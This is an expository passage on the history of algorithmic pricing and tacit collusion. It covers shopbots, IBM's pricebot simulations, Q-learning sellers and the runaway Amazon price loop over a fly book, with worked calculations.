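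By 1996 Baker was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. In *Identifying Horizontal Price Fixing in the Electronic Marketplace* (Baker, 1996), he imagined shoppers using "intelligent agents" to compare sellers from home, and he saw a similar danger in this kind of shopping. If rivals see a price cut and match it almost immediately, few customers switch, so a seller may decide not to cut its price.

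The usual objection is that high prices attract new sellers. Baker replied that a newcomer has to undercut the established shops to win customers, and those shops can match its price before it has sold much. An unknown online shop may also have to spend heavily to convince buyers that it is not a fraud.

Baker distinguished between finding a price that all sellers will accept and keeping them to it. Quick information about prices can help with both, although sellers sometimes find a common price by following a leader. He thought the law should apply only when sellers negotiate and exchange assurances, which a court can forbid. Legal scholars later had to decide how this test applies to algorithms.

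Others raised the same concern about online exchanges where businesses bought from one another. *Antitrust enforcement in electronic B2B marketplaces*, a law-review note, argued that the transparency of these marketplaces and modern rules of evidence would together make collusion there extremely difficult to prosecute.

*Online Prices to Rise?* (August 2000), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, linked to an article predicting that online prices would rise. In the comments, a reader defended the prediction, arguing that online sellers could now react to a rival's price as fast as buyers could. The blogger doubted this, writing that implicit collusion might work for airlines, but that there were already a great many online shops and they could boast of little besides the lowest price.

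### How patient sellers have to be

Economists can calculate how much the number of sellers matters. Suppose N sellers of an identical good all charge the monopoly price, share the buyers equally and together earn a profit of Π in each period. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives to profit one period later relative to profit now. A seller that keeps to the monopoly price expects profits worth

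(Π/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [N(1 − δ)].

A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole market and earns almost Π once. If its rivals then charge marginal cost for ever, it earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore does not pay as long as Π / [N(1 − δ)] is at least Π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. It is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the rest.

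A period here is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously, a profit that arrives in 2.2 years is worth 80% of the same profit today. Five sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price even if rivals took about 2.2 years to notice a cut and respond. If rivals responded within a week, as many as 520 sellers could sustain it.

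Nobody expects 520 shops to price like a monopolist, so something other than impatience usually prevents collusion. Secrecy is one such obstacle. The formula assumes that rivals discover every price cut, but they can't punish a discount they never discover, however patient everyone is. Sellers who can see only their own sales also can't be sure whether a bad week was caused by a rival's secret discount or by weak demand. To deter cheating, they have to start a price war after some bad weeks in which nobody cheated.

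The other obstacle is agreeing on a price. The formula shows that the monopoly price can last once all the sellers charge it, but charging marginal cost forever is also an equilibrium, and so is every price in between. Sellers who cannot talk need another way to arrive at the same price, and the airlines allegedly used ticket dates and footnote codes. Posting current prices on a shopbot mostly solves the problem of secrecy but does less to help hundreds of shops settle on a price.

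### Does it matter how many buyers compare prices?

The calculation so far assumes that every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. In Greenwald and Kephart's shopbot model, only some buyers do, and the rest pick a seller at random. More shopbot users give a colluding seller more reason to undercut, because it wins more customers, but they also make the price war that follows more costly.

In the earlier example, five sellers have a cost of 50 cents and 100 buyers will pay up to $1. If all five charge $1, each earns $10 per period. If 25 of the buyers use the shopbot, a seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost $20, a gain of almost $10. If the sellers then go back to drawing their prices at random, as in the model's equilibrium, each earns $7.50 on average, which is $2.50 less per period than when all five charged $1. If 75 buyers use the shopbot, the gain is almost $30 and the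 later loss is $7.50 per period. In both cases, the gain is about four times the loss in one period.

The same is true in general. With S sellers and a share wB of shopbot users, the gain from undercutting is wB(1 − 1/S) times the margin at the monopoly price, per buyer in the market. The loss in each later period is wB/S times that margin. A loss repeated in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ) times a single loss today, so undercutting does not pay if

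wB(1 − 1/S) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × wB/S.

The share of shopbot users cancels out, which leaves the same condition as before, δ ≥ 1 − 1/S. Hämäläinen (2025) proves this in *Heterogeneous price technologies* for two sellers that track each other's prices. They can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least 1/2, whatever share of buyers compare prices.

Having more shopbot users does increase the gain from colluding and make a secret price cut easier to detect. Colluding raises each seller's profit from $7.50 to $10 when 25 buyers use the shopbot, and from $2.50 to $10 when 75 do. When one seller undercuts the others, each rival's sales fall from 20 units to 15 with 25 shopbot users, which the rival could attribute to bad luck, and from 20 to 5 with 75.

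Hämäläinen also finds that prices can rise without any collusion when a seller can watch a rival's price. When only one of two sellers in the model can see the other's price and respond to it, that seller matches the price and takes all the buyers who compare prices. The other seller then has less reason to set a low price, so it charges more. Buyers end up paying more than they would if neither seller could watch the other, even though neither seller punishes the other.

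### Cheaper search and higher prices

Colin Campbell, Gautam Ray and Waleed Muhanna published a model of repeated competition with buyers' search costs in the journal *Management Science* in March 2005. They found that lower search costs could help sellers collude, raise prices and leave buyers worse off. According to Ohio State University's *Study Challenges Claim That The Internet Promotes Price Competition* (2005), Muhanna thought others had predicted benefits for buyers partly because they used models in which competition ends at a set time.

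The model has two sellers of identical products who can monitor each other only imperfectly. Easier search for buyers can help the sellers collude even if they cannot see each other's prices at all, and the effect is stronger if the same technology lets them watch each other. One possible reason, based on the example with five sellers, is that rivals lose more sales to a price cut when more buyers compare prices, so they are more likely to notice the cut.

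Muhanna's explanation for the public was that the internet made it easier for sellers to monitor each other's prices. Before the internet, a shop whose sales fell could not easily tell whether a competitor had undercut it, so a price cut gave the competitor a temporary advantage. Online, rivals' prices were "essentially one click away". Muhanna probably exaggerated how well ordinary shops could hide their prices before. Stigler's calculations imply that a shop offering a discount to a thousand customers could hardly have hidden it from its rivals. The web's main effect was to let rivals find out sooner and more easily.

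The result also depends on the products being identical. In *Price-Directed Search and Collusion*, Obradovits and Plaickner (2020) review several models. Nilsson (1999) agrees with Campbell and co-authors that easier search can promote collusion when products are identical. Petrikaitė (2016) finds the same for identical products but the opposite when products differ, and Schultz (2005) finds that collusion between sellers of different products becomes harder when more buyers know both prices. Obradovits and Plaickner conclude that the effect of easier search seems to depend decisively on the specific market. Online bookshops are hard to classify because they sell identical books, but buyers care which shop they use.

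Even if prices rise, buyers may gain from easier search. They spend less time looking and, as in Bakos's model, find products that suit them better. In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) mention that better information may also help firms plan. Campbell and his co-authors showed that higher prices can outweigh the effort buyers save on search, but not that they usually do.

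They also had no evidence from real shops when the paper appeared. Muhanna said the team was collecting data on whether online prices were rising and whether businesses were watching their competitors' prices. The best evidence from the period goes against their view. Tang and colleagues studied book prices and found that they fell as more people used shopbots. Collusion might still have kept prices from falling further, but nothing in that study suggests that it did.

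## Pricing agents that follow simple rules

In the debate over visible prices, people still set each seller's prices. From about 1998, researchers in IBM Research's Information Economies project studied what might happen once software set them instead. They simulated small markets in which every seller used an automatic pricing rule, and found that some very simple rules kept prices far above the competitive level.

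### From shopbots to pricebots

In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) expect shopbots to force sellers to automate their pricing. They use the first Harry Potter book as an example. A shopper who spent five minutes checking the three big online bookshops would have found it for $8.97, $8.98 and $8.98. The shopbot DealPilot took 20 seconds to list about 50 combinations of shop and delivery, and the cheapest shop charged $8.47. If buyers could save fifty cents that easily, a shop would have to keep adjusting its prices to keep them. Staff could not do this for millions of titles, so sellers would turn to pricebots.

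Books.com, a small online shop, was already using a pricebot. When a customer showed interest in a book, the program looked up the price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders. It then undercut the lowest of the three, typically by 1% of the retail price, according to Greenwald and Kephart.

In May 1999 Amazon began selling New York Times bestsellers at half price. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon.com Launches Price War in Online Bookselling* (1999) reports that three large rivals announced discounts at least as big within 24 hours. Books.com did not actively change its prices, but customers who used its comparison tool still got the lowest price it found, less another 1%. Amazon apparently wanted more customers, and it cut its prices even though its rivals could respond within a day.

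In November 1999, barnesandnoble.com, one of the shops that Books.com had been undercutting, bought the Books.com web address and trademark and sent visitors to its own home page. InternetNews' *barnesandnoble.com Snags Books.com Domain* (1999) presents this as the purchase of a coveted address and does not suggest that the buyer wanted to stop the undercutting.

Kephart and colleagues thought researchers should study software agents before sellers adopted them widely. They considered it imprudent to use the world's economy as a test bed, so they tried out pricing rules in simulations first. They called these programs "a new species of economic agent", faster than people and perhaps better at narrow tasks, but less flexible. Economists' centuries of experience with human traders might not apply to them. *Software agents and the route to the information economy*, a later overview of the project,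 describes humans as "on the verge of losing their status as the sole economic species". It also reports that software agents had outperformed people in laboratory bidding experiments, which made businesses more likely to use them.

### Three rules for setting a price

The main simulation used the earlier example of a shopbot market, in which five sellers have a cost of 50 cents per unit, buyers will pay up to $1, and 75% of buyers use a shopbot. Greenwald and Kephart put 1,000 buyers into this market and ran it for 100 million steps. At each step the simulation picked one buyer to make a purchase or, much more rarely, one seller to reconsider its price. About 10,000 purchases took place between one seller's turn and the next seller's, so each seller had about 2,000 chances to change its price over the whole run.

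A seller using game-theoretic pricing draws its price at random from the market's Nash equilibrium distribution. It needs to know the number of sellers, their costs and the mix of buyers, but it ignores its rivals' current prices and how well its own past prices did.

A seller using myoptimal (short for "myopically optimal") pricing chooses the price that would earn it the most now if its rivals' prices stayed fixed. That price is always either $1 or one minimum step (0.2 cents) below a rival's price. Suppose the seller's four rivals charge 75, 80, 85 and 90 cents. Out of every 100 buyers, the seller gets 5 if it charges $1, for a profit of $2.50. At 74.8 cents it gets 80, for a profit of $19.84, so it undercuts the cheapest rival. To use this rule, a seller must know its rivals' current prices and the mix of buyers.

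Derivative following requires no information about buyers or other sellers' prices. The seller moves its price by a random amount between 1 and 2 cents and checks its profit. If profit rose, it moves the price in the same direction again, and if profit fell, it reverses direction.

The table shows the results when all five sellers used the same rule. Profits are in dollars per purchase across the whole market, so the equilibrium profit of $2.50 per 100 buyers appears as 0.025. The average prices follow from the profits.

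| Rule used by all five sellers | Profit per seller | Average price paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game-theoretic pricing | 0.0255 | 63 cents |
| Myoptimal pricing | 0.0515 | 76 cents |
| Derivative following | 0.0841 | at least 92 cents |
| Cartel charging the monopoly price | 0.10 | $1 |

Game-theoretic sellers earned about as much as the theory predicts. Myoptimal sellers earned twice as much as that, and derivative followers, which had the least information, earned 84% of what a perfect cartel would have made.

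### The price-war cycle

Whatever their starting prices, myoptimal sellers soon fell into the price-war cycle described earlier, undercutting one another and then jumping back up. Falling from $1 to the floor of 53.125 cents takes about 234 cuts of 0.2 cents each. The sellers then return to about $1 one by one. The cheapest seller raises its price last, which lifts its margin from about 3 cents to nearly 50 cents, and it keeps that margin until another seller undercuts it.

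Because the price falls at a steady rate, it averages about 76.6 cents, halfway between $1 and the floor. The average margin is 26.6 cents, or 5.3 cents for each of the five sellers, close to the 5.15 cents in the simulation. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. It also appears in *Dynamics of price formation on complex networks*, where two sellers at different points on a network each repeatedly choose the best price given the other's.

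Shopbot users lose the most from the price-war cycle. As prices fall, the five sellers stay within 0.8 cents of each other, so comparing them saves almost nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, buyers who pick a seller at random pay about 77 cents and shopbot users pay about 58. In the cycle, both groups pay about 76 cents. Average prices are therefore above the competitive level, but this is hard to describe as collusion in any sense, because every seller undercuts its rivals whenever that is profitable.

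The IBM group worried more about the instability than about the high prices. In another of its models, news brokers chose both a price and which subjects to cover. When they used a form of myoptimal pricing and one subject was more popular than the others, they kept abandoning the less popular subjects to compete over the profitable ones. Readers who wanted the neglected subjects got nothing, and readers as a whole were often worse off despite the lower prices. Kephart and colleagues looked for ways to dampen such cycles. One they favoured was giving sellers enough foresight to avoid starting price wars.

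### Why derivative followers reach high prices

It is less obvious why five sellers who cannot see one another end up near the monopoly price. Greenwald and Kephart gave two explanations in 1999, one in a conference paper and the other in a longer version of that paper.

Greenwald and Kephart explain in the conference paper that price wars between derivative followers break down easily. Suppose seller A charges 92 cents and seller B charges 90, while the other three charge more. If A cuts its price by 1 cent, it still charges more than B and keeps only its 5 random buyers out of every 100. Its profit falls from $2.10 to $2.05, so it starts raising its price again. B has 80 buyers out of every 100 and earns 80 cents more for each cent it adds, as long as it stays below A, so it follows A upwards. Greenwald and Kephart report that prices in their simulations rose much faster and more reliably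 than they fell.

In the longer version, the price war stops even though every undercut succeeds. If A and B keep undercutting each other at the same pace, each is cheapest about half the time and sells an average of 42.5 units per 100 buyers, however low they go, so only the margin changes. When A cuts its price from 90 to 88 cents, its profit falls from $17.00 to $16.15, so A starts raising its price. If A and B raise their prices together, both earn more, so they keep doing so.

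The two explanations are compatible, but only the conference paper's depends on the random size and timing of price changes. Neither paper reports a simulation that would distinguish them, such as one in which every price change is the same size. The longer version's explanation seems more general to the extent that it treats two sellers who move together as one. Each seller's profit then responds to price roughly as a monopolist's would, so a rule that moves prices in the direction of higher profit leads both towards the monopoly price. Greenwald and Kephart mention in a footnote that Steffen Huck and co-authors had seen a similar tendency in a model where firms choose quantities.

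### Whether this was tacit collusion

Greenwald and Kephart called the outcome tacit collusion and wrote that, since the sellers never communicate, "there is consequently nothing illegal about their collusive behavior". On a slide for a talk in August 1999, they described derivative followers as "an effective cartel despite no actual communication". Their remark about the law is consistent with the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, and the two computer scientists made it years before most competition lawyers took an interest in pricing algorithms.

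Derivative followers do not collude in the strict sense, which depends on sellers expecting punishment. A derivative follower's program contains no information about its rivals and no expectations about them. If a rival undercuts it and its profit falls, it reverses direction, lowering its price if it had been raising it and raising its price if it had been lowering it. Because the response can be a price increase, it can't work as a threat.

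Greenwald and Kephart also use the term "tacit collusion" for the market in which every buyer picks a seller at random, where the monopoly price is the Nash equilibrium. They seem to have meant any situation in which all sellers charge about the monopoly price without talking to one another. By the definitions used here, the derivative followers' prices are supracompetitive but not tacitly collusive in the strict sense, and the prices in the random-buyer market are neither.

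They knew the theory of repeated competition. In a footnote to the longer paper, they mention the folk theorem, according to which patient sellers who compete repeatedly can sustain almost any level of profit as an equilibrium. They used it only to explain why they chose the single-round equilibrium as their benchmark, and did not suggest that derivative followers had found one of these other equilibria.

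### One undercutter among four

A more direct test is to let one seller undercut the others and see whether it does worse. The 1999 conference paper mentions that a myoptimal seller does much better than the derivative followers around it. The 2000 survey gives figures for a different market, in which 25% of buyers check one price, 25% check two and 50% check all five. Buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the good costs nothing to supply. The monopoly price is 50 cents, which half the buyers accept, so each of the five sellers in a perfect cartel would earn 0.05.

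In each cell of the table, the first figure is the single seller's profit, and the second is the average profit of the other four.

| Single seller's rule | Four game-theoretic sellers | Four myoptimal sellers | Four derivative followers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 / 0.0129 | 0.0119 / 0.0169 | 0.0536 / 0.0226 |
| Myoptimal | 0.0185 / 0.0109 | 0.0337 / 0.0337 | 0.0690 / 0.0225 |
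| Derivative following | 0.0134 / 0.0159 | 0.0136 / 0.0361 | 0.0387 / 0.0387 |

Five derivative followers earn 0.0387 each. If one switches to myoptimal pricing, its profit rises to 0.0690, which is more than its share of a perfect cartel, and the other four drop to 0.0225 each. These profits are averages over time, so the gain lasts rather than ending in punishment. The market used for the August 1999 talk had a different mix of buyers. There, five derivative followers earned 0.0733 each, and when one switched to myoptimal pricing, it earned 0.1209 and its rivals 0.0523 each.

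Kephart and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns most by being myoptimal, whichever rule the other four use. They expected the derivative followers to switch one by one until all five sellers were myoptimal and earned 0.0337, less than they did at the start. The table covers only markets in which one seller uses a different rule from the other four, so it does not show the intermediate steps. Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro, in *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics*, likewise found that derivative followers do better than myoptimal or game-theoretic sellers when all sellers use the same rule, but that each has an incentive to abandon it.

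Myoptimal pricing requires detailed knowledge of buyers, which real sellers rarely have. Kephart and colleagues accepted that derivative following might be the only choice without it. Even then, derivative followers would probably soon have lost customers to sellers that undercut them. The Books.com rule used only rivals' posted prices, and a seller that undercut the cheapest rival down to a sensible floor would presumably have taken many of the customers that a myoptimal seller would have.

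When the sellers switch to myoptimal pricing, they lose only 13% of their profit and still earn about 2.6 times as much as game-theoretic sellers. Buyers in this model therefore gain little when the apparent cartel breaks up, because the price-war cycle that replaces it also keeps average prices well above the competitive level.

### Pricebots that learn from regret

The longer 1999 paper also tested two kinds of no-regret learning, in which a seller gradually shifts towards prices that would have earned more in the past. Under the external form, the seller in the long run earns at least as much as it would have with the best fixed price in hindsight. The internal form is stricter. A seller that has sometimes charged 60 cents and sometimes 90 has internal regret if it would have earned more by charging 80 cents every time it charged 90, leaving the 60-cent rounds as they were.

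For the external form, Greenwald and Kephart used an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It chooses each price with a probability proportional to (1 + α) raised to the power of the total profit the price would have earned so far. They set α to 0.1, so a price that would have earned 10 units more than another is about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as likely to be chosen. For the internal form, they used an algorithm by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which moves probability away from the price just charged and towards prices the seller regrets not having charged instead.

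Greenwald and Kephart ran each algorithm in a market with two sellers and 100 possible prices. Sellers whose algorithm had no external regret cycled between the monopoly price and the lowest price worth charging. When they made the algorithm give less weight to old results, these price wars became more limited, and over time the sellers charged each price about as often as in the Nash equilibrium.

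The sellers with no internal regret learned to set prices that closely matched the equilibrium distribution in markets where between 10% and 90% of buyers used shopbots. This result was stronger than the theoretical guarantee, which was only that they would reach a correlated equilibrium, a broader category in which one seller's price may depend on another's.

These pricebots adapted to experience, as derivative followers do, yet they ended up with competitive prices. In this model, then, software that adjusted prices by trial and error did not always produce high prices, and the outcome depended heavily on the rule it followed. But the no-regret results come from simulations with two sellers, because the algorithms settled less readily with five. The algorithms also used the profit that every price would have earned, even untried ones, which a real shop would not know. Later work on collusion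 gave much more weight to the difference between the two kinds of regret.

An appendix to the paper, prompted by a discovery of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, shows that the competitive price also depends on how many prices sellers can choose from. If sellers can cut prices by very small amounts, the market has no stable set of prices, but it can have one if the steps are large. Suppose two sellers, each with a cost of 50 cents per item, can charge only 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 cents or $1, and 75% of buyers use a shopbot. If both charge 70 cents, each earns $10 per 100 buyers. A seller that drops to 60 cents gets 87.5 buyers but earns only $8.75, and one that raises its price to $1 earns $6.25, so both stay at 70 cents.

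With very small price steps, buyers in the same market would pay an average of 62.5 cents. A researcher who simulated the six-price version and compared the result with the usual formula could mistake ordinary competition for collusion. Greenwald and Kephart report that myoptimal and no-internal-regret pricebots both reached equilibria of this kind when they could choose from only a limited set of prices.

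### The repricing arms race

A pricebot could also gain by changing its price more often than its rivals. Greenwald and Kephart went back to five myoptimal sellers and let one change its price five times as often as each of the others. The fast seller earned 0.1111 and the others 0.0351 each, because it undercut them far more often than they undercut it.

The reason is that a myoptimal seller is cheapest for a share of the time equal to its share of all price changes. The fast seller makes five out of every nine, so it gets 5/9 of the shopbot users on average, as well as its fifth of the random buyers. With an average margin of 26.6 cents, its expected profit is

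(0.25/5 + 0.75 × 5/9) × 0.2656 = 0.1240,

and the same calculation gives 0.0354 for a slow seller. The formula makes the fast seller's profit somewhat too high but is close for the others. Total profit stays about the same as when all five are equally fast, so speed mainly moves profit from slow sellers to fast ones and does not raise the average price. Derivative followers also gained from speed, and fast enough ones beat slower myoptimal sellers.

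Each seller thus has a reason to change its prices faster than the rest, and Kephart and colleagues at IBM considered an arms race inevitable. They imagined Amazon requesting a million price comparisons a day from DealPilot, barnesandnoble.com responding with a million an hour and Borders with a million every ten minutes. DealPilot would earn nothing from these requests, because pricebots do not read advertisements or buy books, and each request would create several more for the bookshops' own servers. They proposed that shopbots charge pricebots for price information and that shops charge the shopbots.

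Books.com avoided pointless updates by setting a price only when a customer asked for one. Kephart and colleagues noted that if Borders did the same, Books.com would ask Borders for its price, Borders would have to ask Books.com before it could answer, and the loop might never end. They suggested a reverse auction, in which booksellers bid against one another for each customer.

### The $23.7 million fly book

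In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon's marketplace got into a loop of this sort, but theirs pushed the price up. The biologist Michael Eisen explained what happened in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his lab wanted Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

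Eisen followed the two new copies day by day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring that to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak he recorded on 18 April. If bordeebook had started at around $135 and the loop had run once a day throughout, it would have taken about seven weeks to get there. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

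If two sellers had both used the Books.com rule, each charging 99% of the other's price, every full round would have multiplied prices by about 0.98, and prices would instead have fallen until somebody intervened. Prices in such a loop rise if the product of the two multipliers is above one and fall if it is below one.

Each rule made sense on its own. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy. It had very good customer feedback and may have hoped that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted, so that it could buy the book from someone else and keep the difference. Neither program had an upper limit. The pricebots in IBM's simulations would have lowered their prices when buyers stopped buying, but these two kept multiplying each other's prices.

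January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes CNN calling the episode "a robot price war", an odd name because the two sellers were raising their prices. It was not collusion in the strict sense either, since neither seller was holding back from a profitable price cut for fear of the other, and a shopper who only wanted to read the book could buy a used copy for $35.54. Eisen doubted that this was the only case. He noticed it because the price was absurd, and a loop that raised the price of a $35 book only to $50 would probably have gone unnoticed.

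## Pricing agents that learn, from IBM to the first oligopoly studies

A myoptimal seller undercuts its rival even when the rival is certain to undercut it in return, because it considers only immediate profit. From 1998, Kephart and Gerald Tesauro, another IBM researcher, tried to build pricebots that also considered future profits. Tesauro was known for TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself backgammon. They mainly used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run profit of each price in each situation by trial and error. Economists later used it in many of their experiments on collusion.

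### How Q-learning works

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) describes it as a loop in which the learner observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a payoff and then faces a new state. For a pricebot with one rival, the state can be the rival's current price, the action is the pricebot's own price, and the payoff is its profit until the next price change.

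The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of a state s and an action a. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging a now and the best available prices afterwards, with later profits discounted. At the start, the learner knows nothing about buyers or about how its rival sets prices. After each step, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ].

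Here r is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that state. As before, δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose two shops can charge $10, $12 or $15 for a disc that costs them $9, and a hundred people a week buy from the cheaper one. One shop uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Its rival charges $15, and the table's entry for charging $12 in this situation is $1,500. The learner charges $12 and earns $300. The rival then drops to $10, a situation in which the learner's best entry is $800. The new evidence is worth 300 + 0.9 × 800 = $1,020, so the entry becomes

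0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 1,020 = $1,452.

If the rival had stayed at $15, where the learner's best entry is, say, $1,600, the evidence would have been worth $1,740 and the entry for undercutting would have risen to $1,524. The shop earns $300 that week either way, but its estimate of the value of undercutting falls if the rival responds and rises if it doesn't.

A learner that always chose the price with the highest entry might never discover a better one, so it has to experiment. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks a price at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the best one. Under the Boltzmann rule, it chooses each price with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is called the temperature. If two prices have entries of 10 and 9, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. The Boltzmann rule rarely tries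 prices that look bad, whereas the ε-greedy rule tries all prices equally often when it experiments. Researchers often reduce ε or T during learning.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. The environment must also follow fixed rules, so that the profit and the next state depend only on the current state and action, apart from chance.

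The last condition can hold if the rival follows a fixed pricing rule, but not if the rival is also learning. An undercut that the rival ignored last month may start a price war today because the rival has since changed its own table. The learner's older entries then reflect how the rival used to respond. The proof does not cover this case, so two learners might settle down or keep changing indefinitely.

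### A learner against a myoptimal rival

Kephart and colleagues tested Q-learning in a shopbot market with two sellers. As in their table for five sellers, the good costs nothing to supply and buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between zero and $1. At a price of p dollars, a share 1 − p of buyers will buy, so the sellers together earn p(1 − p) dollars per buyer. These earnings peak at 25 cents per buyer, at the monopoly price of 50 cents. The lowest price in the simulations, 3.7 cents, matches a market in which a quarter of buyers check only one seller's price and the rest compare both.

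Two myoptimal sellers go through the price-war cycle between 50 cents and 3.7 cents, and each earns a profit of 0.0892. When a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.5 replaces one of them, it undercuts in the same way while prices are high. But once its rival's price falls below 19.6 cents, the learner drops straight to 3.7 cents. The myoptimal rival then does best by returning to 50 cents, and the learner undercuts it from there. This skips the least profitable part of the price war, raising the learner's profit to 0.1089 and its rival's to 0.1076.

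A rough calculation shows why the learner drops its price to 3.7 cents once the price war reaches about 19.6 cents. With a discount factor of 0.5, a steady profit is worth twice one period's profit. While the price war continues at a price of around p, each seller earns about half of p(1 − p) per period, so continuing is worth about p(1 − p). Dropping to 3.7 cents earns only 0.031 in that period, but the market then returns to 50 cents, where continuing is worth 0.25, or 0.125 after discounting. The drop is therefore worth about 0.156 in total, which is more than p(1 − p) when p is below 19.4 cents. By the same reasoning, a more patient learner should end the price war sooner.

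The sudden drop is profitable because it makes the rival raise its price, giving the learner a high price to undercut. Although the drop looks like a punishment for undercutting, the learner undercuts its rival just as readily as the rival undercuts it. Kephart and colleagues found that the learner behaved essentially like a myoptimal seller when it faced derivative followers or game-theoretic sellers.

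### Two learners

Two Q-learners with the same discount factor did even better. The table compares them with other pairs of sellers. The Nash equilibrium figure comes from the mix of buyers, since each seller can always sell at 50 cents to the one-eighth of buyers who look only at its price.

| Sellers | Profit of each | Share of the joint monopoly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.031 | 25% |
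| Two myoptimal sellers | 0.0892 | 71% |
| Q-learner and myoptimal seller | 0.1089 and 0.1076 | 87% |
| Two derivative followers | 0.1127 | 90% |
| Two Q-learners | 0.1254 and 0.1171 | 97% |

The learners kept undercutting each other instead of settling at the monopoly price, but the price-war cycle was short and, according to Kephart and colleagues, prices never fell below 44 cents. Each war ended when one learner cut its price sharply and the other returned to 50 cents, after which the undercutting began again. A myoptimal rival returned to 50 cents only when the price fell to 3.7 cents, whereas a learner did so after a much smaller cut, presumably because the values in its table reflected the high prices that would follow. If prices had always stayed between 44 and 50 cents, the sellers would have earned at least 0.2464 combined, slightly more than the reported 0.2425, so the averages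 probably include some prices outside this range.

The seller that ended the price wars earned slightly more than half of the monopoly profit, and the other earned less, although the two started out identical. In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) studied this unequal outcome by measuring the Bellman error, the gap between the entries in the table and the values that the update formula implies. When the learners settled on identical pricing rules, the error was zero and learning stopped. In the unequal case, the error stayed small but never disappeared, and both pricing rules kept fluctuating around a solution that the learners could not reach. Kephart and Tesauro called this pseudo-convergence and noted that it does not occur when there is only one learner.

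Learners that gave little weight to later profits typically reached the identical rules, and those that gave them moderate or strong weight came close to the lopsided ones. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Tesauro and Kephart (2002) had two learners compete in three market models. In all three, the learners converged when the discount factor was small, and sometimes converged, exactly or approximately, when it was large. They earned more than sellers with little or no foresight, and their price wars shrank or disappeared. In the shopbot model, whether the two learners reached identical rules also depended on where they started.

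These results come from markets with two sellers, because the table grows too quickly as sellers are added. If each seller can charge 100 prices, the table has 10,000 entries with two sellers, a million with three and 10 billion with five. Kephart and colleagues considered tables impractical to store or train for three or more sellers. They tried replacing the table with a neural network, which was inaccurate and slow to train even with two sellers. Regression trees, which divide the combinations of prices into regions and store a simple estimate for each, worked better. *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions* (Sridharan and Tesauro, 2000) developed this approach. Greenwald and colleagues had reported in 1999 that Q-learning outperformed game-theoretic pricing, myoptimal pricing and derivative following, but called their version "impractically expensive".

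In *Learning competitive pricing strategies by multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Kutschinski, Uthmann and Polani (2003), working outside IBM, let several kinds of adaptive pricing agents learn alongside one another under different levels of competition. They concluded that Q-learning was good at learning best replies, the strategies that earn most against what rivals are doing, but that it needed a lot of training, as it had at IBM. A best reply is often to undercut, so their conclusion does not point to a general tendency towards high prices. It does not rule out high prices either, since the IBM learner's early end to the price war was a good reply to a myoptimal rival.

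### Foresight as a cure for price wars

The IBM researchers treated price wars as the problem and foresight as a remedy. Kephart and colleagues introduced Q-learning by noting that five myoptimal sellers earned only about two-thirds of what a cartel would. They wrote that "sellers might avoid undercutting if they could foresee that it might invite retaliation." This is close to the theory of tacit collusion, but they presented it as a design goal. They described two Q-learners as reaching a "mutually beneficial state", meaning one that benefited both sellers.

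Kephart and colleagues did consider buyers elsewhere in the survey, such as the readers of neglected news subjects. They also analyzed a market in which a single shopbot controlled all price information and charged for it. Nearly every buyer would pay for two quotes, which would push sellers' prices down to just above cost. But the shopbot could charge almost the full value of the good for the quotes, so buyers would gain nothing from the purchase.

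The survey has no similar analysis of what the Q-learners' high prices cost buyers. Tesauro and Kephart's summary of their 2002 paper also lists higher profits and weaker price wars as results without mentioning buyers' losses. An economist might have worried about those losses, but the IBM group was studying how to design agents that would serve their owners and keep markets stable.

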